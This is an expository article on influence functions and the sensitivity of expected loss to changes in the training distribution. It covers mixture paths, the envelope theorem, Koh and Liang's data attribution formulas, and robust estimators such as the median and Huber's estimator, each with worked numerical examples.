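# Influence functions and the sensitivity of expected loss to changes in the training distribution

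## Expected loss and small changes in the data distribution

Fitting a model usually means choosing the parameters that give the smallest average loss over some data. The fitted parameters depend on those data, and so does the loss the model later incurs. An influence function gives the rate at which a quantity, such as a parameter or an expected loss, changes as one data point gains a little weight relative to the others. The idea goes back to Frank Hampel's work in the 1970s on the stability of statistical estimators. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to modern machine learning. The same calculus also covers broader classes of change, such as a shift toward a different population or the most damaging shift of a given size.

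Several research communities study the effects of small changes in the data distribution. Statisticians worry about outliers. *Visually Communicating and Teaching Intuition for Influence Functions* (Fisher and Kennedy, 2018) recounts that Hampel wanted to know how much an estimator moves when the sample changes slightly. Operations researchers choose a stock level or a portfolio to minimize expected cost, and they worry that the probability model behind the choice is wrong. *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2020) lists modelling simplifications, incomplete information, data errors and finite samples among the reasons the model might be wrong. Machine learning researchers start from something a trained model does and look for the training data responsible, which they call data attribution. *Under the Influence*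 (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) names debugging, data curation and payment to rights holders as uses. The communities overlap more than their different vocabularies suggest. For example, *Data Attribution at Scale*, a tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning, treats one branch of attribution as a classic statistical problem, "weighted refitting".

### Loss, fitted parameters and curvature

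Let z stand for a data point and θ for the model's parameters. The loss ℓ(z, θ) is a number that measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on z. It might be a squared prediction error, or the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to a text. The expected loss is the average of ℓ over a distribution P:

L(θ, P) = E_P[ℓ(z, θ)].

The fitted parameters θ(P) are the values of θ that minimize L(θ, P), where P is the training distribution. P can be an idealized population or the empirical distribution of n data points z₁, …, zₙ. The empirical distribution gives each point probability 1/n, so L(θ, P) is the average (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ). If training also penalizes large parameters, ℓ can include the penalty, as it does in Koh and Liang. Another common distribution is the point mass δ_z, which puts all its probability on the point z. The expected loss under δ_z is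 the loss at that point, L(θ, δ_z) = ℓ(z, θ).

The gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ) is the vector of first derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, and it points in the direction in which the loss at z rises fastest. At θ(P), the gradients of individual points are generally not zero, but their average over P is zero, because otherwise a small step would lower the expected loss further. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L(θ, P) at θ(P), and it measures how sharply the expected loss curves upward as the parameters leave the minimum. Koh and Liang assume that the expected loss curves upward in every direction and that θ(P) is the only minimum. The definitions here rely on the same assumption, which neural networks usually violate.

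Estimating a mean is about the simplest example there is. The data points are numbers x, the parameter θ is a single number, and the loss is ℓ(x, θ) = ½(θ − x)². If P has mean m and variance s², expanding the square gives

L(θ, P) = ½(θ − m)² + ½s².

The expected loss is smallest at θ = m, the mean of P, where it equals half the variance. The gradient of the loss at a point x is θ − x, and the Hessian is 1 for every P. If P has mean 0 and variance 1, then θ(P) = 0 and the minimum expected loss is 0.5. The expected loss depends on P only through its mean and variance.

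### The mixture path

To change P gradually, choose another distribution Q and mix the two:

P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ.

A draw from P_ε comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from Q with probability ε. As ε grows from 0 to 1, the mixture moves from P to Q. Fisher and Kennedy also write this path as P + ε(Q − P), where Q sets the direction of the change and ε sets its size. The rate at which a quantity changes at ε = 0 is its directional derivative toward Q. Operations researchers call the same construction contamination. In *Stress Testing for Risk-Averse Stochastic Programs*, for example, Dupačová and Kozmík use a point mass Q to represent one scenario that the original model left out.

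For the mean, let Q be the point mass at x = 3 and let ε = 0.1. The contaminated distribution has mean 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the fitted value moves from 0 to 0.3. The average of x² is now 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, and subtracting 0.3² leaves a variance of 1.71.

Adding a point to a finite dataset is a step along this path. If P gives weight 1/n to each of n points, then a new point z brings every weight to 1/(n + 1), which is the mixture of P and δ_z at ε = 1/(n + 1). Removing a point means walking the path backwards, to a negative ε. At ε = −1/(n − 1) the weight of z is

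(1 − ε)/n + ε = 1/(n − 1) − 1/(n − 1) = 0,

and each remaining point has weight 1/(n − 1), as it should in a dataset of n − 1 points. This works only because z has some weight to lose. In a continuous population a single point has probability zero, and any negative ε would give it a negative probability.

The example corresponds to a dataset of ten values. Nine of them have mean 0 and variance 1, and adding a tenth at 3 corresponds to ε = 1/10, which raises the mean to 0.3. Removing the outlier from all ten values corresponds to ε = −1/9, which returns the mean to (10/9) × 0.3 − (1/9) × 3 = 0.

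Machine learning papers usually put removal at ε = −1/n instead. The difference is one of bookkeeping. Koh and Liang, and after them Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, add a term ε ℓ(z, θ) to the average loss without taking any weight away from the other points:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ).

The weights here sum to 1 + ε. Dividing by that sum recovers the mixture path, with ε/(1 + ε) in place of ε, so −1/n becomes −1/(n − 1). Dividing by a positive constant does not change the fitted parameters, but it does change the minimum value, because the undivided sum also varies with the total weight. Measuring the size of the loss therefore requires the divided version.

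Groups of points fit the same scheme, with Q spread evenly over the group. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how fine-tuning examples affect a language model's tendency to abstain, or decline questions it cannot reliably answer. They picked 2.5% of the examples and either doubled their weight or deleted them, which on the mixture path means ε of about 0.024 and −0.026. They also tried keeping each instruction in these examples and rewriting the response. Rewriting moves probability from one point z to a different point z′, so it follows another path, where Q is the whole rewritten dataset and ε = 1 completes the change. Across four models, rewriting shifted abstention in the intended direction much more strongly and consistently than doubling or deleting did. A description of a change in the data therefore has to specify the direction Q as well as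 which examples change.

### Three questions about the loss

The question "How does the expected loss change when the data change?" can mean at least three things, depending on whether we refit the model and which data we average the loss over.

Suppose nobody refits. A fixed model, with parameters θ(P), meets data from P_ε, and its expected loss is L(θ(P), P_ε). Because an expected loss is an average, it splits along the path for any fixed θ:

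L(θ, P_ε) = (1 − ε)L(θ, P) + εL(θ, Q).

This is linear in ε. In the example, θ stays at 0, the loss at the outlier is ½ × 3² = 4.5, and the expected loss rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.9. A company faces this situation when it has already placed its orders and demand differs from the forecast. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study this situation for a decision x whose cost also depends on a random quantity. They don't assume a particular Q, so they consider the worst distribution within some distance of P.

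A different question is how well any model could do on the changed data. The optimal value V(P) is the smallest expected loss that any parameters achieve on P, and the quantity of interest is now V(P_ε), with the parameters free to follow the data. For the mean it is half the variance, so it rises from 0.5 to 0.855. It could not have exceeded 0.9, since a refitted model can always keep the old parameters. Dupačová and Kozmík use this fact, together with a lower bound, to bracket the optimal value without solving the problem again for every ε:

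(1 − ε)V(P) + εV(Q) ≤ V(P_ε) ≤ (1 − ε)V(P) + εL(θ(P), Q).

The lower bound holds because no single θ can do better on the mixture than two separate models, one fitted to P and one to Q. The bounds in the example, 0.45 and 0.9, are far apart, but they can be much closer. Dupačová and Kozmík built an investment problem from the prices of twelve assets on the Prague Stock Exchange and chose a Q with 20% more variance than P. Their objective gave extra weight to the worst outcomes, and similar bounds hold for objectives of that kind. In the three-stage version, the two bounds at an even mixture of P and Q differed by only 0.06%.

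In data attribution, the model is retrained on P_ε but evaluated on a fixed target distribution T, so the expected loss is L(θ(P_ε), T). The change in the data affects this loss only through the parameters. If T is the clean population P, the contaminated mean of 0.3 has expected loss ½ × 0.3² + 0.5 = 0.545, slightly worse than the original 0.5. If T is instead a single test point at x = 3, the loss falls from 4.5 to ½ × 2.7² = 3.645. Because the same outlier raises the loss on one target and lowers it on the other, whether a training point is harmful depends on the target.

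Researchers choose T to suit the behaviour they want to explain. Koh and Liang use one test point. *Concept Influence* (2026) allows any differentiable function of the parameters, such as the total loss over a fixed test set. Luo and colleagues used 300 held-out questions on which a model should abstain, and scored it by the average log-probability of an abstaining answer, which is a loss with its sign reversed. The direct way to find one training point's effect on T is leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without the point and comparing the results. This takes one training run per point, which Sindlinger and colleagues note is infeasible for large language models. A formula that needs only the model already trained is appealing because it avoids these runs.

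The last two questions are easy to confuse because L(θ(P_ε), T) becomes the optimal value V(P_ε) when T changes with the training data. Suppose an analyst removes the outliers from both the training and test sets and reports the improvement. In the running example, the expected loss drops from 0.855 to 0.5, a gain of 0.355. If both models are evaluated on the clean population, the loss drops only from 0.545 to 0.5, a gain of 0.045. The other 0.31 comes from making the test easier.

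## Three derivatives of expected loss

The expected loss L(θ, P) depends on the parameters θ and the distribution P, and a change in the data can affect it through either one. Only P changes when the model is fixed, whereas retraining the model and evaluating it on a fixed target distribution changes only θ, by an amount that depends on the curvature of the training loss. For the optimal value, both θ and P change, but the change in θ has no first-order effect.

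### The fixed model and the optimal value

Because the expected loss of a fixed model is linear in ε, its derivative is the slope of that line:

L(θ(P), Q) − L(θ(P), P) = E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ],

where both averages use the parameters θ(P). The derivative gives the exact change for every ε up to 1. Dupačová, in *Scenario Based Stochastic Programs*, notes that the change divided by ε is the same for every ε, so there is no limit to take. The loss need not be smooth either. The formula works equally well for an error rate, which counts each prediction as 0 or 1. In the running example the derivative is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, which accounts for the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.9 at ε = 0.1.

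The optimal value is V(P_ε) = L(θ(P_ε), P_ε), in which ε appears twice. The chain rule gives one term for each appearance:

dV/dε = [L(θ(P), Q) − L(θ(P), P)] + ∇L(θ(P), P)′ dθ/dε at ε = 0.

The prime turns a column vector into a row, so that the product is a single number. The last term is the effect of refitting, and it is zero because the gradient of the expected loss vanishes at the minimum. What remains is the derivative for the fixed model,

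dV/dε = L(θ(P), Q) − V(P).

Economists call this result the envelope theorem. Neither the Hessian nor the movement of the parameters appears in it.

Each choice of θ gives a straight line in ε, and V(P_ε) is the lowest of these lines at each ε, their lower envelope, which gives the theorem its name. The line for θ(P) touches the envelope at ε = 0 and never passes below it. If the envelope has a well-defined slope there, the line must have the same slope, or the two would cross. This argument doesn't differentiate the loss with respect to θ, so it applies even when θ comes from a list of whole numbers. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, proved that the formula holds for any set of choices wherever the optimal value is differentiable. When several parameter values tie for the minimum on P, the envelope can have a kink at ε = 0. Dupačová states continuity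 conditions under which the rate of change as ε increases from 0 is the smallest value of L(θ, Q) − V(P) among the tied parameter values.

A minimum of straight lines is concave, so the linear formula never underestimates the optimal value. Dupačová and Kozmík use this formula as the upper bound in their bracket. In the running example, it gives 0.9, while the true optimal value is 0.855.

Kopa and Dupačová, in *Contamination and stress testing in stochastic programming*, solve essentially the same example with a constraint added. Their P puts probability ½ on 0 and ½ on 2, so it has mean 1 and variance 1, and their contaminating point is −2, three units below the mean. The loss is the squared error without the factor ½, and the decision must lie between 0 and 1. With weight t on the new point, the best decision is 1 − 3t until t reaches 1/3, where it hits the boundary and stays at 0. The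 optimal value is 1 + 8t − 9t² for t up to 1/3 and 2 + 2t after that. (Half its value at t = 0.1 is 0.855, as before.) The optimal value can be differentiable where the fitted parameters are not. At t = 1/3 the slope of the decision jumps from −3 to 0, but the optimal value has slope 2 on both sides. The envelope formula gives the same slope, since the decision 0 has expected loss 4 on the new point and 2 on P.

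The derivative also takes little computation because it has no Hessian. Dupačová considers planning problems with two stages, where a planner commits to a decision, learns which scenario has occurred, and then makes the best available correction. Adding a scenario enlarges the optimization problem and would normally mean solving it again. The derivative requires only the cost of the existing decision in the new scenario, including the cost of the best correction. If that total is no higher than the current optimal value, including the scenario cannot raise the minimum expected cost. For the mean, a new point at 0.5 has loss 0.125, which is below the current optimal value of 0.5, and giving it 10% of the weight lowers the optimal value to about 0.461.

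### The retrained model on a fixed target

For a fixed target T, the calculation must find how fast the parameters move. The refitted parameters θ(P_ε) minimize the expected loss on the mixture, so the gradient there is zero:

(1 − ε)∇L(θ(P_ε), P) + ε∇L(θ(P_ε), Q) = 0.

This stationarity condition holds for every small ε, so the left side has derivative zero as well. Let g_Q = ∇L(θ(P), Q) and g_T = ∇L(θ(P), T) be the gradients of the expected loss under Q and T at the original parameters. Differentiating the condition at ε = 0 gives

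−∇L(θ(P), P) + g_Q + H dθ/dε = 0.

The first term is zero because θ(P) minimizes the loss on P. Solving for the movement of the parameters, and then applying the chain rule to the loss on T, gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g_Q,

d/dε L(θ(P_ε), T) = −g_T′ H⁻¹ g_Q.

The derivation assumes that the refitted parameters vary smoothly with ε. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) derives this from the implicit function theorem by assuming that the training loss is strongly convex and so has a single minimum.

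The vector −g_Q points in the direction that lowers the loss on Q fastest, and adding weight to Q pushes the parameters that way. How far they move depends on the curvature of the training loss on P, measured by H. Where the curvature is sharp, even a small step raises that loss a lot, so the parameters barely move, but along a flat direction they can move far. If the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, equal pushes move the parameters 100 times as far along the flatter one. The inner product of g_T with this movement gives the first-order change in loss on the target T. If g_T′ H⁻¹ g_Q is positive, adding a little weight to Q lowers the loss on T.

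Because H is symmetric, adding a little Q to the training data changes the loss on T at the same rate as adding a little T would change the loss on Q. When Q and T are the same, the derivative is −g_T′ H⁻¹ g_T, which cannot be positive, so to first order, adding data from T does not increase the loss on T.

For the mean, suppose the target has mean 1 and variance 1. The original estimate of 0 has expected loss ½ × 1² + 0.5 = 1. The gradients are g_T = 0 − 1 = −1 and g_Q = 0 − 3 = −3, and H = 1, so the derivative is −(−1)(−3) = −3. At ε = 0.1 the formula gives a loss of 0.7. The refitted mean is 0.3, and its actual loss is ½ × 0.7² + 0.5 = 0.745. The outlier lowers the loss here because it pulls the estimate toward the target's mean.

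The error of 0.045 comes entirely from the curvature of the loss on T, because the mean is exactly 3ε, which is linear in ε. As ε grows, the estimate reaches the target's mean at ε = 1/3 and then overshoots it. At ε = 2/3 the estimate is 2 and the loss is back at 1, but the linear formula gives −1, which is impossible for a squared loss. In most other models the parameters also follow a curved path, which adds a second source of error.

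The same derivation covers training losses that are not simple averages over data points. Deng, Tang and Ma (2024), in *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*, study cases such as Cox regression, which models the time until an event such as death. Each term of its loss compares one patient with all the patients still at risk, so removing a patient changes many terms at once. The usual method of weighting each patient's own term does not capture this. The formula for dθ/dε stays the same, except that the rate at which the gradient of the whole loss changes as P moves toward Q replaces g_Q. They approximate that rate with a finite difference over a small step. Across survival analysis, network embedding and search ranking, their estimates closely resembled the results of leave-one-out retraining and took as little as a thousandth of the time.

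### The loss on the original distribution

If the target is the training distribution itself, g_T = ∇L(θ(P), P) = 0 and the derivative is zero for every Q. The fitted parameters are already the best ones for P, so a small displacement in any direction costs nothing to first order. To measure the damage, expand the loss on P to second order around its minimum. For a small displacement Δ,

L(θ(P) + Δ, P) ≈ V(P) + ½ Δ′HΔ.

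Retraining on P_ε gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g_Q. Substituting this, one factor of H cancels one of the inverses, and the excess loss is

L(θ(P_ε), P) − V(P) ≈ ½ε² g_Q′ H⁻¹ g_Q.

Corrections to Δ of order ε² can be ignored here because they change the loss only at order ε³. For the mean, g_Q = −3 and H = 1, so the excess loss at ε = 0.1 is ½ × 0.01 × 9 = 0.045. This value is exact because the loss is quadratic and the mean is linear in ε.

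The excess loss on P is proportional to ε², so it falls by a factor of 100, to 0.00045, when the outlier's share falls from 10% to 1%. On the target with mean 1, the change in loss shrinks only by a factor of about nine, from −0.255 to −0.02955. A small contamination can therefore have almost no effect on test loss for the original population and still matter for a different one.

The same expression also explains why the optimal value was 0.855 and not 0.9. Carried to second order, its expansion is

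V(P_ε) ≈ V(P) + ε[L(θ(P), Q) − V(P)] − ½ε² g_Q′ H⁻¹ g_Q.

The last term is what refitting saves on the mixture. To this order, refitting gains as much on the new distribution as it loses on the old one, 0.045 in the example. The values at ε = 0.1 are:

| Model and evaluation data | Loss at ε = 0 | Exact loss at ε = 0.1 | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model on P_ε | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Refitted model on P_ε (optimal value) | 0.5 | 0.855 | 0.9 |
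| Refitted model on T, with mean 1 and variance 1 | 1 | 0.745 | 0.7 |
| Refitted model on P | 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.5 |

Statisticians have long used the second-order term to find influential observations. Their measure is Cook's likelihood displacement, which *Perturbation selection and influence measures in local influence analysis* (2008) defines as twice the fall in the original log-likelihood when the perturbed estimate replaces the original one. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood, this equals 2n times the excess loss on the n original data points. The displacement has slope zero at the unperturbed fit, so Cook studied its curvature. *Nonlinear Simplex Regression Models* (2018) gives his 1986 formula for the curvature as 2|l′Δ′ℓ̈⁻¹Δl|, where l is the direction of the perturbation and ℓ̈ is the Hessian of the log-likelihood. When the perturbation changes the weights of the data points,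 each column of the matrix Δ is the gradient of one point's log-likelihood. The product Δl is a weighted sum of these gradients, like g_Q, and Cook's curvature is g_Q′ H⁻¹ g_Q up to constant factors.

### Upweighting a point and altering it

Koh and Liang take Q to be a point mass at a training point z and T a point mass at a test point z_test. The two gradients become ∇ℓ(z, θ(P)) and ∇ℓ(z_test, θ(P)), or g_z and g_test for short. Their formulas for upweighting z are

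influence on the parameters = −H⁻¹ g_z,

influence on the test loss = −g_test′ H⁻¹ g_z.

The derivatives agree with those along the mixture path, even though the other weights are not reduced. Shrinking all the original weights by the same factor does not change the parameters to first order, because the original gradients average to zero.

Logistic regression shows what the terms contribute. Let x be a vector of inputs, y a label equal to 1 or −1, and σ the function that converts the score θ′x into the probability that the label is 1. With x_test and y_test for the test point, Koh and Liang obtain

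−y_test y · σ(−y_test θ′x_test) · σ(−yθ′x) · x_test′ H⁻¹ x.

The factor σ(−yθ′x) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label of the training point. If this probability is 50% for one point and 1% for another, the first has 50 times the influence of the second, other things being equal. The inverse Hessian can change the sign of the influence. When Koh and Liang left it out in a test that separated handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful, because pixel values are never negative and so the product x_test′x cannot be negative either. With the inverse Hessian included, many of these images turned out to be harmful.

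For a model with p parameters and n training points, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. Koh and Liang avoid this by solving once for the vector H⁻¹g_test, using a method that needs only products of H with other vectors. They then compute the influence of every training point as minus the dot product of this vector with the point's gradient.

Altering a training point instead of reweighting it uses a different Q. Let Q be the full training set with z replaced by z_δ, a copy whose input has changed by δ. Because the original gradients average to zero,

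g_Q = (1/n)[∇ℓ(z_δ, θ(P)) − ∇ℓ(z, θ(P))].

Moving all the way to Q means setting ε = 1, so the predicted change in the parameters is

−(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇ℓ(z_δ, θ(P)) − ∇ℓ(z, θ(P))].

The change δ may be large, or discrete like the replacement of a word, because the path moves weight gradually from the old point to the new one. A step of ε = 1 is small in its effect when n is large, since only one of n points differs. If δ is itself small and the input is continuous, the difference of gradients is approximately [∇ₓ∇ℓ(z, θ(P))]δ, where ∇ₓ∇ℓ is the matrix of derivatives of the gradient with respect to the input. The predicted change in test loss is then

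−(1/n) g_test′ H⁻¹ [∇ₓ∇ℓ(z, θ(P))] δ.

If the outlier among the ten values with mean 0.3 changes from 3 to 4, the gradient θ − x falls by 1 and the formula raises the mean by 1/10 to 0.4, which is correct. Koh and Liang print one version of the parameter estimate with −1/n instead of the correct 1/n, which would lower the mean to 0.2. The version that follows, for small δ, has the correct sign. Koh and Liang also omit the factor 1/n when they first define the influence of an altered input on the loss, but include it when they explain how to compute that influence.

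They used this derivative to attack an image classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. Starting from one training image, they nudged each pixel in the direction that most raised the loss on a chosen test image, retrained the classifier's last layer, and repeated the process up to 100 times. The altered image had to look the same as the original when stored at ordinary 8-bit precision. For 335 of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction. They recomputed the derivative after each round, so the attack relied on the formula only for short steps.

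### Signs, scales and removal

Published influence scores use different sign conventions, so the same effect can be positive in one paper and negative in another. In an upweighting score such as Koh and Liang's, a positive value marks a harmful point, since giving it more weight raises the test loss (*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, 2025). Bae and colleagues subtract ε ℓ(z, θ) from the average loss, so their ε measures downweighting and a positive score marks a helpful point. Sindlinger and colleagues also drop the minus sign, then adjust the gradients for curvature and rescale them to unit length so that unusually large gradients do not dominate. The resulting scores lie between −1 and 1 and can rank training points, but they no longer predict the size of a change in loss.

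The scale depends on whether the Hessian is taken of the average loss or of the sum. If H is the Hessian of the average loss, the Hessian of the sum is nH, so its inverse already contains the factor 1/n. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, use the sum, so their score estimates the effect of removing a point without a further factor of 1/n. Deng, Tang and Ma also find that the derivative toward a point mass and the derivative with respect to that point's weight in the sum differ by a factor of n.

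| Work | Score for the test loss | Positive score means | Multiply by this to predict removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | −g_test′ H⁻¹ g_z | z is harmful | −1/n |
| Bae and colleagues | g_test′ H⁻¹ g_z | z is helpful | 1/n |
| Rubinstein and Hopkins | g_test′ (nH)⁻¹ g_z | z is helpful | 1 |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | g_test′ H⁻¹ g_z, rescaled | z is helpful | no factor applies |

The step for adding a point has the opposite sign to the step for removing one. *CUPID* (2025), a method for choosing training data for robots, multiplies an upweighting score by −1/n for a point it leaves out and by 1/n for a point it adds. Its scores refer to a performance metric, so if higher values of the metric are better, a positive upweighting score marks a helpful point, whereas for a loss it marks a harmful one.

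Using −1/n for removal also introduces a small error even in the simplest case. The ten values have mean 0.3, and the gradient at the outlier is 0.3 − 3 = −2.7, so the upweighting influence is 2.7. Multiplying this by −1/10 gives a predicted fall in the mean of 0.27, but removing the outlier actually lowers it by 0.3. The mixture-path step of −1/9 gives exactly 0.3.

For models with many parameters, correcting the total weight is not enough, because removing a point also removes its share of the curvature. Rubinstein and Hopkins compare the linear formula with a Newton step, which uses the Hessian of the remaining points:

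θ(P) + (nH − H_z)⁻¹ g_z,

where H_z is the Hessian of the loss at the removed point z. In linear and logistic regression, this is the same as dividing the linear estimate of the parameter change by 1 − h. The number h is the point's leverage, its share of the curvature in the direction it pulls. Every value contributes equally to the curvature when the model is a mean, so h = 1/10 and the corrected change is 0.27/0.9 = 0.3.

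In linear regression without a penalty, the leverages add up to the number of parameters. With 1,000 data points and 10 parameters, the average leverage is 1% and the correction hardly matters. With 500 parameters, the average is 50%, and the linear formula predicts only half the true change in the parameters when a point of average leverage is removed. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) also describes influence functions as capturing the qualitative effect of a removal but often underestimating its size, especially in high dimensions.

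Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this with logistic regression on five image, email and audio classification tasks. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training points, refitted the model, and compared the actual changes in predictions and losses with the estimates. The linear formula typically predicted changes that were too small. The sum of the corrected estimates for individual points was close to the true change in nearly every case. The two methods agreed when there were many more data points than parameters, or when a strong penalty on large parameters added curvature that remained after data were removed.

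## The influence function of a single data point

Hampel defined the influence function for any statistic that depends only on the distribution of the data. Write S(P) for such a statistic, which could be a mean, a fitted parameter or an optimal value. Its influence function at P is

IF(z) = lim [S((1 − ε)P + εδ_z) − S(P)] / ε as ε falls to 0,

the directional derivative toward a point mass at z. Hampel developed it in his 1968 doctoral thesis and published it in 1974 under the name "influence curve". Looking back, Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, described the method as a one-step Taylor expansion of a statistic, a technique that engineers and physicists had long used for ordinary functions.

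### The expansion around a distribution

Richard von Mises had introduced expansions of this kind in the 1940s. Draw n points independently from P and let P_n be their empirical distribution. If the derivative toward any distribution Q is the average of IF over Q, a full step from P to P_n gives

S(P_n) ≈ S(P) + (1/n) Σ IF(zᵢ).

The textbook chapter *Functional Delta Method* points out a gap in this argument. The derivative describes a small step in a fixed direction, but the direction from P to P_n changes with every sample, so the remainder is not guaranteed to be small. The chapter assumes that it is small as a working hypothesis. For the mean, the remainder is zero because the mean is linear along every mixture path.

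The average of IF over P is zero. A mixture of P with itself is still P, so the derivative toward P vanishes, and that derivative is E_P[IF]. For fitted parameters the influence is −H⁻¹g_z, which averages to zero because the gradients do. The error S(P_n) − S(P) is then roughly an average of n independent terms with mean zero. By the central limit theorem it is approximately normal, with variance

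E_P[IF(z)²] / n.

The mean square of the influence function is therefore the estimator's asymptotic variance, which is the limit of n times its variance as the sample size n grows. When θ is a vector, the asymptotic covariance matrix is H⁻¹ E_P[g_z g_z′] H⁻¹. Nagy (2025) proves the result in *Robust Statistical Methods* for statistics that are smooth enough in P.

The jackknife uses the same formula to estimate standard errors from leave-one-out retraining. The lecture notes *Estimates Viewed as Functionals* compute (n − 1) times the drop in the estimate when each point is removed. This is the change along the mixture path divided by the step −1/(n − 1), so it approximates the point's influence. For the outlier in the ten-value example, it exactly equals that point's influence, 2.7. The squares of all ten influences add up to 17.1, and dividing by n(n − 1) = 90 gives a variance of 0.19 for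 the mean, or a standard error of about 0.44. The outlier alone accounts for 43% of that variance.

### Gross-error sensitivity

If a small fraction ε of the data is bad and all of it lies at z, the estimate moves by about ε IF(z). Spreading the bad data over several points averages their influences, so it cannot do more damage than the worst single point. Hampel called the largest absolute influence of any point the gross-error sensitivity:

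γ* = sup |IF(z)|.

The product εγ* then approximates the largest error that a fraction ε of arbitrary data can cause.

The mean, as an estimator of the centre of a standard normal distribution, minimizes half the expected squared error. Its influence function is therefore −H⁻¹g_z, where H is the Hessian of the expected loss and g_z is the gradient of the loss at a data point z. Here H = 1 and g_z = −z, so the influence of z is z itself. Since z can lie arbitrarily far from the centre, the supremum of the absolute influence, γ*, is infinite.

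The median minimizes the expected value of |θ − x|. The gradient is −1 for points above θ and 1 for points below, whatever their distance. The loss at a single point has a kink, but its average over a standard normal distribution is smooth, with curvature H = 2φ(0) ≈ 0.798 at the median, where φ is the density. Mixing in a point with small weight ε therefore moves the median toward that point by about ε/0.798 ≈ 1.25ε. *Estimates Viewed as Functionals* derives the same rate without using a loss. For a point above the median, the new median m satisfies (1 − ε)Φ(m) = ½, where Φ is the normal distribution function. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives dm/dε = ½/φ(0) = √(π/2) ≈ 1.25.

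Peter Huber's estimator lies between the two. Its loss is half the squared error up to a distance k, and beyond that it continues as a straight line:

ℓ(x, θ) = ½(θ − x)² if |θ − x| ≤ k, and k|θ − x| − ½k² otherwise.

The gradient is the same as for the mean near the centre, and its size never exceeds k. Only points within k of the centre contribute curvature, so H is the probability that a point falls in that range. At the common cut-off k = 1.345, this probability is 0.821 and γ* = 1.345/0.821 ≈ 1.64.

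If an outlier at 3 gets 10% of the weight, the mean moves from 0 to 0.3, Huber's estimate to 0.18 and the median to 0.14. If the outlier is at 300 instead, the mean moves to 30 and the other two stay at 0.18 and 0.14.

### The price of bounded influence

The mean's influence has a mean square of E[x²] = 1. The median's influence is always 1.25 in size, so its mean square is π/2 ≈ 1.57. The median loses precision in the middle of the data, where a point at 0.1 shifts it as much as a point at 100. It needs about 157 observations to match the precision of the mean with 100, an efficiency of 64%. Huber's estimator has an asymptotic variance of 1.05 and an efficiency of 95%.

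These figures assume that the data are exactly normal. Suppose instead that 10% of the points come from a normal distribution with the same centre and three times the standard deviation. The asymptotic variances become:

| Estimator | γ* at the standard normal | Variance, normal data | Variance, 10% from the wider distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | infinite | 1 | 1.80 |
| Median | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.80 |
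| Huber, k = 1.345 | 1.64 | 1.05 | 1.30 |

The mean no longer has any advantage over the median, and Huber's estimator performs much better than both. Nagy finds that if the contaminating distribution is five times as wide, less than 3% contamination is enough for the median to outperform the mean. Contamination on this scale occurs in real data. In Nagy's first example, a cluster of 47 stars, four giants (8.5% of the data) visibly distort both the mean and the estimated covariance.

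Hampel proved that clipping the gradient limits influence with the smallest increase in asymptotic variance. For normal data, Huber's estimator has the smallest asymptotic variance of all location estimators that solve an equation in the gradients and have the same bound on γ*. The estimator moves closer to the mean as k rises and closer to the median as k falls.

The efficiency lost by bounding the influence function depends on the distribution. An estimator reaches the smallest possible asymptotic variance only if its influence function is proportional to the score, the derivative of the log-density with respect to the parameter. The normal score is x, which is unbounded, so no estimator can have both full efficiency and bounded influence at the normal distribution. The Laplace distribution, whose density falls off as exp(−|x|), has a score of constant size, and the median is fully efficient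 there even though its influence is bounded.

### From parameters to expected loss

For a retrained model evaluated on a fixed target T, a point's influence on the expected loss is g_T′ IF(z), where IF(z) is its influence on the parameters. The size of this product is at most the length of g_T times γ*, where γ* is now the largest length of the vector IF(z). Bounding a point's influence on the parameters therefore bounds its influence on the loss, provided the target's gradient is finite. If the target is a single test point that could lie anywhere, the gradients at test points must also be bounded. They are bounded with Huber's loss, and under the standard normal distribution no training point can then change the loss at any test point at a rate above 1.345 × 1.64 ≈ 2.2. With squared error the rate is −x_test x, which is unbounded in both points.

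The converse is false. When the target is P itself, g_T is zero, so every training point has zero influence on the loss, even for the mean. Yet an outlier at 300 with 10% of the weight moves the mean to 30 and raises the expected squared-error loss on P from 0.5 to 450.5. The same contamination moves the median by at most 0.14, so its expected squared-error loss on P stays below 0.51 wherever the outlier lies. The first derivative of the loss is zero for both estimators, and the median's loss stays low because the contamination can move the median only a short distance.

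The influence function of the optimal value, ℓ(z, θ(P)) − V(P), is bounded only if the loss is. For the median it is |x| − 0.80, which grows without limit as x moves away from the median, although the median itself hardly changes.

How fast this influence grows matters when we want to estimate the loss itself. With squared error, the optimal value is half the variance, and its influence function is ½(x² − 1). In the early twentieth century, Ronald Fisher favored measuring spread by the standard deviation, while Arthur Eddington favored the mean absolute deviation, whose influence grows only linearly. Nagy calculates that Eddington's measure is 88% as efficient as Fisher's for exactly normal data. The two are equally efficient if about 2 in 1,000 observations come from a normal distribution three times as wide, and Eddington's is twice as efficient if 5% do.

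### The breakdown point

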